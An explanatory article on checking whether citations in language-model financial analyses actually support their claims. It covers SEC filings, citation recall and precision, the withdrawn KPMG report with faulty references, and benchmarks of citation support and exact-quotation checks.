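# Validating evidence citations produced by language models in financial analysis

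## What it means for a citation to support a financial signal

Investment firms and software makers use language models to read company accounts and news and turn them into figures, memos and trading signals. The models sometimes produce statements that no document contains, or attach a real number to the wrong year, so designers usually require them to cite their evidence. Citation validation means checking those citations, by software, people or both, before anyone relies on the output.

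A signal is a structured output meant to inform an investment or risk decision. It includes an assessment, such as "negative, confidence 0.8", and the claims and citations behind it. A claim is one checkable statement, such as "second-quarter revenue rose 8%". A citation points from the claim to its evidence, which may be a document, page, passage, table cell or web address. The evidence supports the claim if, read in context, it establishes the claim as stated. Most of the difficulty comes from evidence that is about the same subject as the claim but doesn't establish it.

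### The documents

Much of the evidence comes from filings, the reports that a company must submit to its regulator. In the United States, the regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its guide for investors, *Form 10-Q*, lists the main types: the annual report on Form 10-K, the quarterly report on Form 10-Q, and Form 8-K for specified events in between. A company files a 10-Q only for the first three quarters of its fiscal year, so if a model cites a "fourth-quarter 10-Q", that filing should not exist. Corporate Finance Institute's *Form 10-Q* explains that the financial statements in a 10-Q are unaudited, whereas those in a 10-K are fully audited.

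This calendar may change, because the SEC proposed in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) to let companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of their 10-Qs. It was still a proposal in late November, when a group of professors criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). If the rule passed, any checking software that assumes three 10-Qs a year would need rewriting.

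Filings also carry XBRL, machine-readable tags that record what each number is. Since 2018 the regulator has been phasing in a version that puts the tags in the same document people read, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*. The Open Risk Manual's *XBRL Fact* describes each tagged fact as a value joined to an accounting concept (such as profit or assets), a business entity, a period and a unit. Further labels can narrow the fact, for example to one business unit's revenue. These attributes make up the number's binding, meaning the company, concept, period, unit and scope it refers to. Companies do mis-tag figures, and investors and analysts have complained about it, according to XBRL US's *Improving the Quality of Public Company Data*.

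### From filing to trade

A typical pipeline first gathers filings from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, and articles from a news feed, converts them to text, and stores each with an identifier and a version. *An Auditable LLM-RAG Architecture for Financial Document Intelligence and Decision Support* (2026), from the University of Calabria, describes software that then cuts the text into chunks of 768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Consecutive chunks overlap by 128 tokens, so a sentence at a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them. The software then labels each chunk with the companies, stock tickers and topics in it.

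For each question, the software searches these chunks both by meaning and by exact wording. The search by meaning finds "sales increased" for a question about revenue growth. The search by exact wording finds tickers, dates and percentages, where a near match is useless. A second stage re-ranks the results, and the language model writes its answer from the top passages instead of relying only on what it learned in training. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. It makes citation practical because the software records which passages it supplied, but that record does not show whether the search found the right passage or whether the model's sentence follows from it.

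The model extracts claims from the passages, each with a pointer to its chunk, and combines them into a signal. Designers often prescribe a fixed format, with fields for the direction, confidence, claims and citations, so that the validator can read the result. The validator is the program that checks the claims and citations and decides whether the output may be used. The Calabria validator links citations to stored chunks, tests whether the passages support the answer, and compares the important numbers with the source. A validator can also abstain, neither accepting nor rejecting the output, when the evidence is inconclusive. Its most serious mistake is a false accept, in which it accepts a claim that is wrong or that its citation does not support.

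How much harm an unsupported citation does depends on who or what uses the signal. The Calabria team built their pipeline for analysts, explicitly not to automate investment decisions, and did not test whether it improves those decisions. Other systems do trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, counted 80 systems that turn market information into orders, position changes or portfolio allocations and that researchers had evaluated on historical data, in simulation or in live markets. An analyst who doubts a figure can open the filing, but if the signal goes straight to an order, the validator may be the last check on the evidence.

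### Four questions about one citation

Suppose an invented manufacturer, Marlow Pumps, files a second-quarter 10-Q whose income statement shows revenue of $540 million for the three months to June 30, up from $500 million a year earlier. A pipeline reads the filing and produces the signal "positive, confidence 0.8", with the claim "second-quarter revenue rose 8%" and a citation to the income statement. The arithmetic is right, because (540 − 500) / 500 = 0.08.

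Software can check whether a cited source exists by confirming that EDGAR holds the filing and that the filing has the cited page. This takes little computation and no understanding of finance, and it catches invented documents and dead web addresses. However, it would also pass a citation to an irrelevant page, such as the company's list of directors.

One test of a citation is whether the source contains the claim's words or number. A plain text search for "8%" would reject Marlow's citation even though the claim is correct, because the income statement contains 540 and 500 but not "8%". If the model had cited the whole filing instead, and a footnote mentioned a loan at 8% interest, the same search would accept the citation even though the loan has nothing to do with revenue. Text search suits exact quotations much better than derived figures.

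A citation supports a financial claim only if the source ties the figure to the same period and part of the business as the claim. For example, management's commentary might say "revenue rose 8%" under a heading about the first six months or the European division. That sentence would not support a claim that the whole company's revenue rose 8% over the full year. Such errors are easy to miss because the number does appear in the source.

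Researchers treat support for a claim as textual entailment. A premise entails a hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise in its ordinary sense must also accept the hypothesis. "Revenue was $540 million, against $500 million a year earlier" entails "revenue rose" and contradicts "revenue fell". It neither entails nor contradicts "customers are more satisfied". Models trained on such pairs can grade citations automatically, but they use only the two texts they are given. If the software put the heading "six months ended June 30" in a different chunk, the model cannot use it.

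A source can support a claim and still be false. Marlow's managers may have booked July deliveries in June to make the quarter look better. The 10-Q would then contain the figures and support the claim, but the 8% would be false. Comparing the memo with the filing more carefully would never reveal this, since the two agree. Auditors examine the annual accounts, and the SEC must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, but these checks are slow compared with a trading signal, and fabricated news stories get no such review. An independent source would help, meaning evidence that did not pass through the same feed, file or author, such as payment records from Marlow's customers. A news article rewritten from Marlow's press release would not be independent.

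The questions are ordered from easiest to hardest to check, but failing an early one does not determine the answers to later ones. For example, a model can cite a nonexistent page for a correct claim. A validator that does not distinguish "unsupported" from "false" will mislead readers of its log.

### Calculations and background knowledge

Financial analysis often involves figures like the 8%, which appears nowhere in the income statement. *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such cases. It has 1,008 questions, each drawing on two companies' 10-Qs for the same fiscal quarter. Annotators, most of them with finance training or work experience, wrote the answers and split them into clauses. They labeled each clause with the paragraph numbers of its supporting evidence and any financial concepts the reasoning depends on, chosen from a supplied list. If a clause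 involves a calculation, they also attached a short Python program.

One model answer in the benchmark compares the liquidity of two oil producers, EOG and NOG. EOG had current assets of $9,928 million and current liabilities of $4,273 million, while NOG had $412.796 million and $428.010 million. Comparing their liquidity requires dividing assets by liabilities, which gives a current ratio of about 2.32 for EOG and 0.96 for NOG. It also requires knowing that the current ratio indicates whether a company can cover its short-term obligations, and that a value under 1 can mean strain. If the citation includes only the balance sheets, the person checking it must guess which steps the model took. If it also includes the calculation and the concept, the checker can rerun the calculation and dispute the concept. Marlow's citation would need the two revenue cells, the formula, and the convention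 that growth compares a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year.

The eight models that Long and colleagues tested did this unevenly. GPT-4o scored highest overall, with 13.7 out of 15 from an LLM judge, a language model that graded the answers and their evidence. That score calls for caution because the judge was also GPT-4o. Measured against the annotators' own choices, GPT-4o looks much weaker. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, its best scores were 56.5 for picking the evidence paragraphs and 43.4 for the numbers. Part of that gap may be harmless, since an answer that adds correct but unrequested figures loses precision. But the judge's scores also correlated least with those of human experts on whether the reports back the claims (0.63, compared with 0.85 for the total score).

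At most 29.8% of GPT-4o's programs ran. In a sample of failures, nearly half came from calling a function without its inputs, which is a clerical error more than a financial one. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and models have since become much better at programming, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The types of error are likely to stay relevant longer than the scores. In 150 of GPT-4o's outputs, 25% of the errors involved wrong, missing or superfluous evidence, 20% involved misread or miscalculated numbers, and 15% involved background knowledge, as when the model attached the formula for net profit margin to a clause that only gave net income.

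Automatic scoring can also miss errors. In one output, the model calculated a water utility's plant as about 82% of total assets. The division gives 81.4%, and the researchers classed this as a calculation error, but their number matching tolerates a relative difference of 1%, so it would accept 82. The code score records whether a program runs, so it can miss a wrong formula.

### Facts and forecasts

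Suppose Marlow's citation passes on all four questions, with the calculation attached. The revenue claim is then as secure as a citation can make it. But the "positive" signal is a forecast about Marlow's shares or its credit, while the 10-Q describes a quarter that has already ended.

A model that cites 8% revenue growth to forecast a rise in the share price needs a further premise, for example that investors had expected less than 8%. If they had expected 12%, the same figure might send the shares down, and a second model could cite it for a "negative" signal. Both citations would be accurate and fully support the stated fact, but the signals contradict each other, so the citation alone cannot establish that either signal is right.

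Filings sometimes contain forecasts, but a forecast does not establish what will happen. If Marlow's management writes that it expects revenue of $2.2 billion for the year, the filing supports only the claim that management expects this. A citation cannot support the "confidence 0.8" either. Testing that figure requires a long run of signals issued at 0.8, to see whether about 80% of them came true, and no document available on the day a signal is issued contains those later outcomes.

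Long and colleagues distinguished facts from inferences by labelling the inferences. One GPT-4o answer explained a software company's losses by its "growth-focused strategy" and Chevron's profits by its market presence, and cited paragraphs from both companies' reports. They marked the citation as an error because the sentence was predictive and drew on earlier clauses, so the model should have presented it as an inference. A validator can apply the same rule to a signal by requiring documents for the facts and a list of supporting facts for the forecast.

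### Counting over a whole memo

A memo contains many claims, so comparing two systems requires summary measures. The usual two, citation recall and citation precision, come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which used human graders. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. A citation that supports only part of a claim still counts towards precision if the claim's citations together fully support it and none does so alone. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated a slightly different version of these measures with an entailment model.

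Here is an invented ten-claim memo on Marlow. The recommendation itself is not among the ten, since no document could fully support it.

| Claim | Citations | What the evidence establishes | Claim fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue was $540 million | 1 | All of it | Yes | 1 |
| 2. Revenue rose 8% | 1 | All of it, after a division | Yes | 1 |
| 3. Gross margin widened | 1 | All of it | Yes | 1 |
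| 4. Growth came from higher prices and a new plant | 2 | One half each | Yes | 2 |
| 5. Net debt fell | 2 | All of it from the balance sheet; nothing from a page on leases | Yes | 1 |
| 6. The order backlog grew | 1 | All of it | Yes | 1 |
| 7. Second-quarter cash flow rose 15% | 1 | A 15% rise over six months | No | 0 |
| 8. Marlow raised its guidance and will buy back shares | 1 | The guidance only | No | 0 |
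| 9. Marlow gained market share | 0 | Nothing | No | 0 |
| 10. The largest customer renewed its contract | 1 | All of it | Yes | 1 |

Seven of the ten claims have full support, so citation recall is 70%. Eight of the memo's eleven citations count, so citation precision is about 73%.

Recall and precision reflect different faults. Claim 9, which has no citation, lowers recall but does not affect precision. A system that attached every document it had to every claim could raise its recall, but its precision would fall sharply and the analyst would have to search for the relevant page. Neither measure reflects whether the sources are true or how important each claim is. If the "positive" signal depends mainly on cash flow, claim 7 matters most, and an analyst who saw only the 70% would not know that it had failed.

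The scores also depend on how the evaluator divides the text into claims. If claim 8 is split in two and its citation stays with the half about guidance, Marlow's memo has eleven claims, eight of them supported. Recall rises to 73% and precision to 82%, although the memo's information and evidence haven't changed. Liu and colleagues counted whole sentences, which can each contain several claims, so scores computed their way can't be compared with scores computed claim by claim.

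## Sources that do not exist or do not say what is claimed

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how organisations use agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) to serve customers. All 45 of its citations were in short case studies of companies and public bodies. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* concluded that only five of the 45 accurately pointed to a real source.

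GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking references, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults. Its tool searches the open web and academic databases for each cited work, according to Fortune (2026). An in-house expert also looked for matches, which took some investigation because KPMG's endnotes gave little more than a title, a publisher and a year. The Financial Times confirmed that passages GPTZero had flagged were wrong, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

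GPTZero found probable matches for 28 of the 40 faulty citations, but KPMG had paraphrased the title or given the wrong author or date. For example, KPMG listed a blog post about Transport for London as the transport authority's own work. The other 12, such as "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025", were too vague to identify. GPTZero did not show that any of the 45 citations was completely invented.

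Many of the claims had worse problems than the references. KPMG cited a 2019 press release from East Japan Railway as evidence that the company uses AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but the release doesn't mention AI. The "agents" in the source for a case study on the telecoms company KPN were people, not AI. For the 33 citations that had a match, GPTZero's expert rated how well the closest one supported the claim. The two sets of verdicts combine as follows.

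| Verdict on the reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Too vague to identify | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 12 |

The numbers are small, and GPTZero describes its check of the claims as selective. Still, a validator that accepted only the references marked "exists" would have accepted four that did not fully support their claims and rejected eleven that did. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), four organisations (UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and the National Health Service) told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI. GPTZero had marked the citations for all four as not supporting the claims, although the UBS article was one of the five sources it accepted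 as real.

KPMG replied that it had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to be published, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. It also said it expects staff who use AI to validate the content and verify independent sources. GPTZero inferred from the pattern of errors that an AI research tool was to blame, because people rarely paraphrase titles throughout a reference list or mistake an article's subject for its author. However, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

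In its *Chasing the Hallucinations* series, GPTZero later examined four reports from PwC Middle East. It judged four citations fake and found more than a dozen claims that the cited sources did not support. According to International Accounting Bulletin, PwC Middle East said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in an agriculture paper by Accenture's African arm and IE University, according to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). Accenture said that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, and that it would correct and republish the paper.

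All of these were published business reports, not trading systems. They show what the mistakes look like, but not how often a pipeline that reads company filings makes them.

### What an existence check catches

One of the PwC reports cited a paper on air quality in Riyadh, with authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers, but GPTZero found no such article in that volume. An existence check works well for journal articles because a volume has a fixed list of contents. EDGAR is similar, so a validator can with some confidence reject a cited filing that is missing from it.

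The open web has no such list. A search may miss a page because its owner has moved it or put it behind a paywall, or because the writer got the title slightly wrong. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms because it flags anything it cannot verify online. Tech Times UK says of the Accenture figures that a flagged citation may be a real publication with a wrong date or author. A validator that cannot find a web source should therefore abstain, or pass the citation to a person, before anyone calls the source fake.

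A citation is easier to check when it includes a web address or filing number. Neither software nor a patient expert could determine whether the Alza.cz endnote was valid, but either identifier would have allowed a lookup in seconds. Designers can require one in the signal's format. They can also store a copy of each page as the model read it, since web sources disappear. A citation to KPMG's report would have passed an existence check in November 2025, but KPMG had taken the report down by the following summer.

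### Scoring links, relevance and support separately

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PwC's US firm measured how far a working link can be trusted. They studied deep research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and write a cited report.

The agents write in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting such as headings and links. A program called a parser first tidies the spacing and removes blocks of code, because brackets in code can look like citations. It arranges the remaining text as a tree and collects the numbered references, footnotes, links within sentences and bare web addresses, expanding a range such as 1–3 into three references. It then merges duplicate addresses, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. The parser doesn't use a language model, so the same report always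 produces the same pairs.

If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also applies it to earlier sentences in the passage that have no citation. Suppose an agent writes one sentence each about Marlow Pumps' new plant, order backlog and revenue, and then links to the income statement. The parser pairs all three sentences with the income statement, and the first two pairs fail even if the agent meant the link only for revenue.

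Next, the software fetches each distinct web address and extracts the page's content. Every pair then gets three scores, each either 0 or 1:

- *Link Works* is 1 if the address returns readable content. It is 0 for a missing page, a timeout or a paywall, so a correct citation to a subscription news service can fail.
- *Relevant Content* is 1 if an LLM judge decides that the page is about the same topic as the claim. The judge sees at most 5,000 characters of the page.
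- *Fact Check* is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates, or is consistent with them. It is 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

The third score, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, is closer to a measure of support. A true claim scores 0 if the page leaves it out, and a false claim scores 1 if the page repeats it. "Consistent" is also a looser standard than entailment. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it, and whether such judges are reliable is a separate question.

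### Results for 14 models

The researchers describe a set of 130 general research questions, but each model may have answered only about 30. Every success rate they report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions. In the table, "cited report" is the share of questions for which the model produced valid citations, and "support" is the Fact Check score.

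| Model | Cited report | Working links | Relevance | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
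| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the gap between the last two columns matters more than the ranking. The three open-source models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) usually failed to produce a cited report. For each of the other eleven, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations were relevant, but the share that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4's share of working links rounded to 100.0%. Assuming every page that supported its claim was also relevant, about half of GPT-5.4's relevant citations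 failed to support their claims, compared with about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's.

The gap is less surprising because an agent searches by topic, so it gets pages on that topic whether or not they contain the fact in the claim. A relevance check mostly confirms that the search worked. The Accenture paper credited AI with 99.1% accuracy in detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador, but GPTZero said the cited study was about cocoa in Africa, Tech Times UK reported. A link to that study could pass both the link check and the relevance check.

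Checking relevance is likely to be even less informative for company filings, because every page of Marlow's 10-Q is available and concerns Marlow. A model could cite the page on legal proceedings, or last year's income statement, for "second-quarter revenue rose 8%", and a relevance check might accept either. Onweller and colleagues did not test systems that search a private or fixed collection of documents, so their percentages may not apply to a filings pipeline.

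### Why more searching lowered support

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with different limits on tool calls, the requests an agent sends to its search software. With a limit of 2 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 78.6% on support. Its score fell to 45.9% at 10 calls, stayed between 35% and 43% from 30 to 100, and dropped to 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80.0% at 2 calls to 61.2% at 50 and 57.9% at 150. Both models stayed above 92% on links and relevance at every limit. The researchers report an average drop in support of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points, the average of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6.

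Their explanation is information overload. As an agent reads more pages, it has more facts to combine and is more likely to attach one to the wrong source. The steady link and relevance scores fit this explanation, since they suggest that the agents kept finding suitable pages but made errors when writing from them. The researchers also argue that providers whose models cite more are less accurate. The evidence for this is weaker, because Anthropic's lead comes mainly from two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and its other three scored within OpenAI's range.

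The decline could have other explanations. An agent limited to two calls may write a few broad claims, while one that has made a hundred may include many specific figures, which are harder to support. The scoring could also contribute, because the judge compares a sentence with each source separately. Marlow's claim about higher prices and a new plant needs both of its sources to support it, so it could score 0 on both pairs. If agents that read more pages write more sentences like this, their scores will fall even if their reports are no less accurate.

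The figures are also somewhat uneven. GPT-5.4's score fell most between 2 and 10 calls, when it still had few sources to confuse. In the main benchmark, where the proprietary models made between 73 and 211 calls, it scored 47.7%, higher than at any limit of 10 or more calls in the second experiment. The samples may also be small. Claude Opus 4.6's percentages at 10 calls are consistent with as few as 39 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

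A direct test of overload would give a model a fixed set of claims to source and add unrelated pages to its reading. If the cited sources then supported fewer of the claims, the extra reading would be the likely cause. Onweller and colleagues changed only the limit on calls, so the length and content of the reports could change along with the amount of reading. Their result still gives analysts a reason not to assume that a memo with a long list of sources needs less checking.

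## Checking exact quotations from company filings

If a model cites only a link to a page, the reader has to find the relevant line. If the model must also copy the exact line containing its number, software can search the filing for that line without using another language model. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measures how much protection this gives.

The Filing-Evidence benchmark has 1,000 questions about 90 filings: the latest 10-K and 10-Q from each of 45 large US companies as of mid-November 2026. Each question asks for one figure and comes with three pages in random order. For 875 questions, these are the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one. For the other 125, none of the pages contains the figure, and the correct response is "not found". The answer key comes from the companies' XBRL tags.

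Nandula tested ten open models, each from a different developer. They have 7 to 21 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so each fits on a single consumer graphics card. A firm might choose such a model to keep its documents on its own machines, but all ten are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Four checks on each answer

The model returns a value, a scale such as "millions", a page number and a quotation, or else "not found". A program then checks each answer that gives a figure:

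1. Parse the answer. Reject it if it is not in the required format.
2. Look up the cited page. Reject the answer if that page is not one of the three supplied.
3. Search the page for the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing. Reject the answer unless the exact wording appears as one continuous passage.
4. Search the quotation for the value. Reject the answer if the value is missing.

The program doesn't use the answer key, so a firm could run it on live questions. Nandula used the key only afterwards, to count the wrong answers that had passed.

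Suppose the income statement of Marlow Pumps has the line "Revenue 540 500". A model passes if it answers "540, in millions" and quotes this line. The third check rejects a made-up quotation, such as "Revenue reached $540 million", and the fourth rejects a quotation of the line for operating costs. The calculated 8% growth figure would also fail. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a validator that handles calculations by applying the last two checks to each number used in them.

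These checks can also reject correct answers. The prompt asked for the complete line, but 923 of the 5,293 correct answers quoted something else, such as part of a line. They passed only because the program accepts any continuous passage. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) report in *Hybrid AI Patterns* that a strict quotation rule lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on extracting facts from 60% for the model alone to 45%, because the rule rejected correct values.

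### How many wrong answers pass

In the table, accuracy is the share of the 875 answerable questions for which the model gave the right value with evidence that passed. A passing error is a wrong value that passed all four checks on an answerable question. In the plain setup, the model answers once. In the retry setup, it gets a second attempt if a check fails, and in the reasoning setup, it works through the problem at length before answering.

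| Model | Plain: accuracy | Plain: passing errors | Retry: accuracy | Retry: passing errors | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: passing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 84.5% | 36 | 74.6% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 77.4% | 118 | 80.7% | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 64 | 76.2% | 72 | 81.3% | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 110 | 73.0% | 111 | 82.3% | 61 |
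| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 77 | 69.6% | 86 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 117 | 64.3% | 134 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 102 | 62.7% | 124 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 151 | 60.8% | 167 | – | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 105 | 42.4% | 105 | 54.4% | 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 70 | 17.3% | 70 | – | – |

Accuracy in the plain setup ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%. Across all three setups, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were passing errors. The models did best on current-period figures from the main financial statements (79.2% on average) and worst on business segments (46.0%) and numbers in prose (41.4%).

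An analyst who sees only the answers that pass needs to know what share of them are right. In the plain setup, Qwen3.5-9B gave 724 right answers and 36 passing errors. It also failed to return "not found" for one of the 125 unanswerable questions, so at most one invented figure passed. At least 724 / (724 + 36 + 1), or about 95%, of its passing answers were therefore right. Phi-4 gave 501 right answers, 151 passing errors and at most nine invented figures that passed, so its share is about 501 / (501 + 151 + 9), or 76%.

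With the same four checks, about one passing answer in 20 was wrong for one model and about one in four for the other. To know how far to trust a passing answer, a firm has to measure the error rate for its own model, on a mix of questions like its own. Gemma-3-12B, for example, failed to say "not found" on 28 of the 125 unanswerable questions, so its passing answers would be less reliable in a pipeline whose search often misses the right page.

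The lowest error counts are the least certain. An AI assistant reviewed the questions in samples of 100 and found fault with two in the final sample. At that rate, about 20 of the 1,000 questions could be faulty, which would hardly affect the result for Phi-4 but might explain some of Qwen3.5-9B's 36 errors.

### The right line and the wrong column

One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025, a gain or loss on certain financial contracts that the bank reports outside its net income. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line from the bank's 10-Q, "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", but answered −2,874 (in millions) instead of 3,145.

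The quotation doesn't show what the four columns are, but the previous year's filing does. Bank of America's 10-Q for the third quarter of 2025 gives 636 for that quarter and 3,145 for the nine months. It lists the two quarterly figures first and the newer year before the older one. In the same order, the columns in the 2026 filing would be:

| | Quarter to Sept 2026 | Quarter to Sept 2025 | Nine months to Sept 2026 | Nine months to Sept 2025 |
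|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net change in derivatives ($ million) | (1,496) | 636 | (2,874) | 3,145 |

The model chose a figure for the right length of period but the wrong year, so it reported a loss of $2.9 billion instead of a gain of $3.1 billion. All four checks passed because the answer had the right format, the page was one of the three supplied, the quotation was exact, and 2,874 appeared in it. The same quotation would have passed with any of the four figures.

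Errors of this kind, where the model takes the wrong figure from the right line, made up 30% of the 944 passing errors in the plain setup. Another 57% were errors of scale or unit. For example, Marlow's "Revenue 540 500" comes from a table with "in millions" at the top. If the model answers "540, in thousands", its figure is a thousand times too small, but "540" is in the quotation and none of the four checks uses the scale that the model reports. In both kinds of error, the information that would expose the mistake is in a heading outside the quoted line.

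Only the remaining 13% of the errors were figures for some other item. These percentages are approximate because Nandula's grading code sorted the errors by fixed rules and a planned manual review was not done. The models made most of their scale errors on pages that stated the units. Thirty of the answerable questions came from pages that did not, but leaving them out lowers the share of scale errors only from 57% to 54%.

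Nandula suggests making the model also quote the column heading and the statement of units, then checking that they apply to the chosen figure. The checking is harder, because a model could quote "nine months" and "2025" correctly and still wrongly pair them with 2,874. The software therefore needs the table's structure to determine which column each figure is in. *FinVerify* has a language model record the period and unit of each quoted number, but its quotation check doesn't guarantee that those labels are right. The data that companies file alongside their reports can settle many such cases. This is worth doing because much stronger models also attach figures to the wrong period or unit.

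Quotations from prose have the same limitation. *VERA-8B* (2026), a paper on audit risk, gives the example of a "material weakness", a serious gap in a company's financial controls. A filing may use the phrase to describe a current problem or one the company has already fixed, or may include it only as boilerplate. An exact quotation of the phrase would pass the check in all three cases.

### Numbers that match by chance

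Requiring the value to appear in one quoted line is much stricter than requiring it to appear somewhere in the document. *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, measured the effect of narrowing the search on FinanceBench, a public set of questions about real filings. People had already marked 2,400 model answers as correct, incorrect or refused, and 1,617 of the answers contained a figure. Searching the whole filing for each figure flagged only 3.6% of the wrong answers, while searching only the page with the evidence flagged 57.4%.

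The median filing contained 1,270 distinct numbers, against 69 on the evidence page, so a wrong figure will often match something in the full document. The page search's 57.4% is probably optimistic for live use, because the software searched the page that FinanceBench lists as the evidence. A validator in live use has only the page that the model cites, which may be the wrong one. More than half of the answers that the page search flagged were correct. Many FinanceBench answers are ratios or averages that do not appear in the filings.

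To validate a calculated figure, software would have to check the particular calculation that the model says it made. Accepting any figure that simple arithmetic on the cited numbers could produce excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers, including nearly all the wrong ones. With dozens of numbers to combine, some calculation can produce almost any figure.

Chance matches are also common outside finance. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. Annotators traced 211 reported results back to the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A plain search for the value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported results.

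To see how often a wrong number would match by accident, the researchers added 7 to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported values, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Of these altered values, 88% matched some number in the agent's files. Those files often hold far more numbers than a company filing, so the rate doesn't apply directly to filings, but accidental matches occur in the same way as in the FinanceBench test.

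Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a stricter checker. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each matching number in the files, and it certifies the result only if the overlap is large enough and greater than for any of ten decoys. Annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified results to be properly supported. However, the checker certified only about 23% of results in fresh papers, and most of those it left uncertified were sound. Such a validator should therefore abstain when it finds no good match, instead of marking the claim false. For a filing, the comparison would have to include column headings, because Bank of America's row label fits all four figures equally well.

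### Retrying after a failed check

When an answer fails a check, many designers send it back to the model with the reason. Nandula's retry setup did this once, telling the model which check had failed but not the correct answer. Accuracy rose for all ten models, by between 0.1 and 3.9 percentage points. However, errors that passed the checks also increased for seven of the models and stayed the same for the other three.

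Retries could not have reduced the number of passing errors (wrong answers that pass the check), because the program retries only the answers it rejects. But a retry can add new ones. If the model is told that its value isn't in its quotation, it can correct the value, or it can keep the wrong value and find a line that happens to contain it. Either answer passes the check. Of Phi-4's 177 retried answers, 16 became passing errors.

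Across the ten models, retries produced 204 more right answers and 79 more wrong answers that passed, so about 72% of the newly passing answers were right. Of the answers that passed on the first attempt, 85% were right. Both percentages count only answerable questions. The retried questions may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, an answer that passed only on the second attempt deserves less trust, so a validator's log should record how many attempts each answer took.

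Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, worked out a ceiling for this kind of retry, using programming tasks instead of filings. Even if every retry succeeds, the tasks with a wrong first answer that passed remain wrong:

maximum success rate = 1 − (wrong first answers that passed ÷ all tasks)

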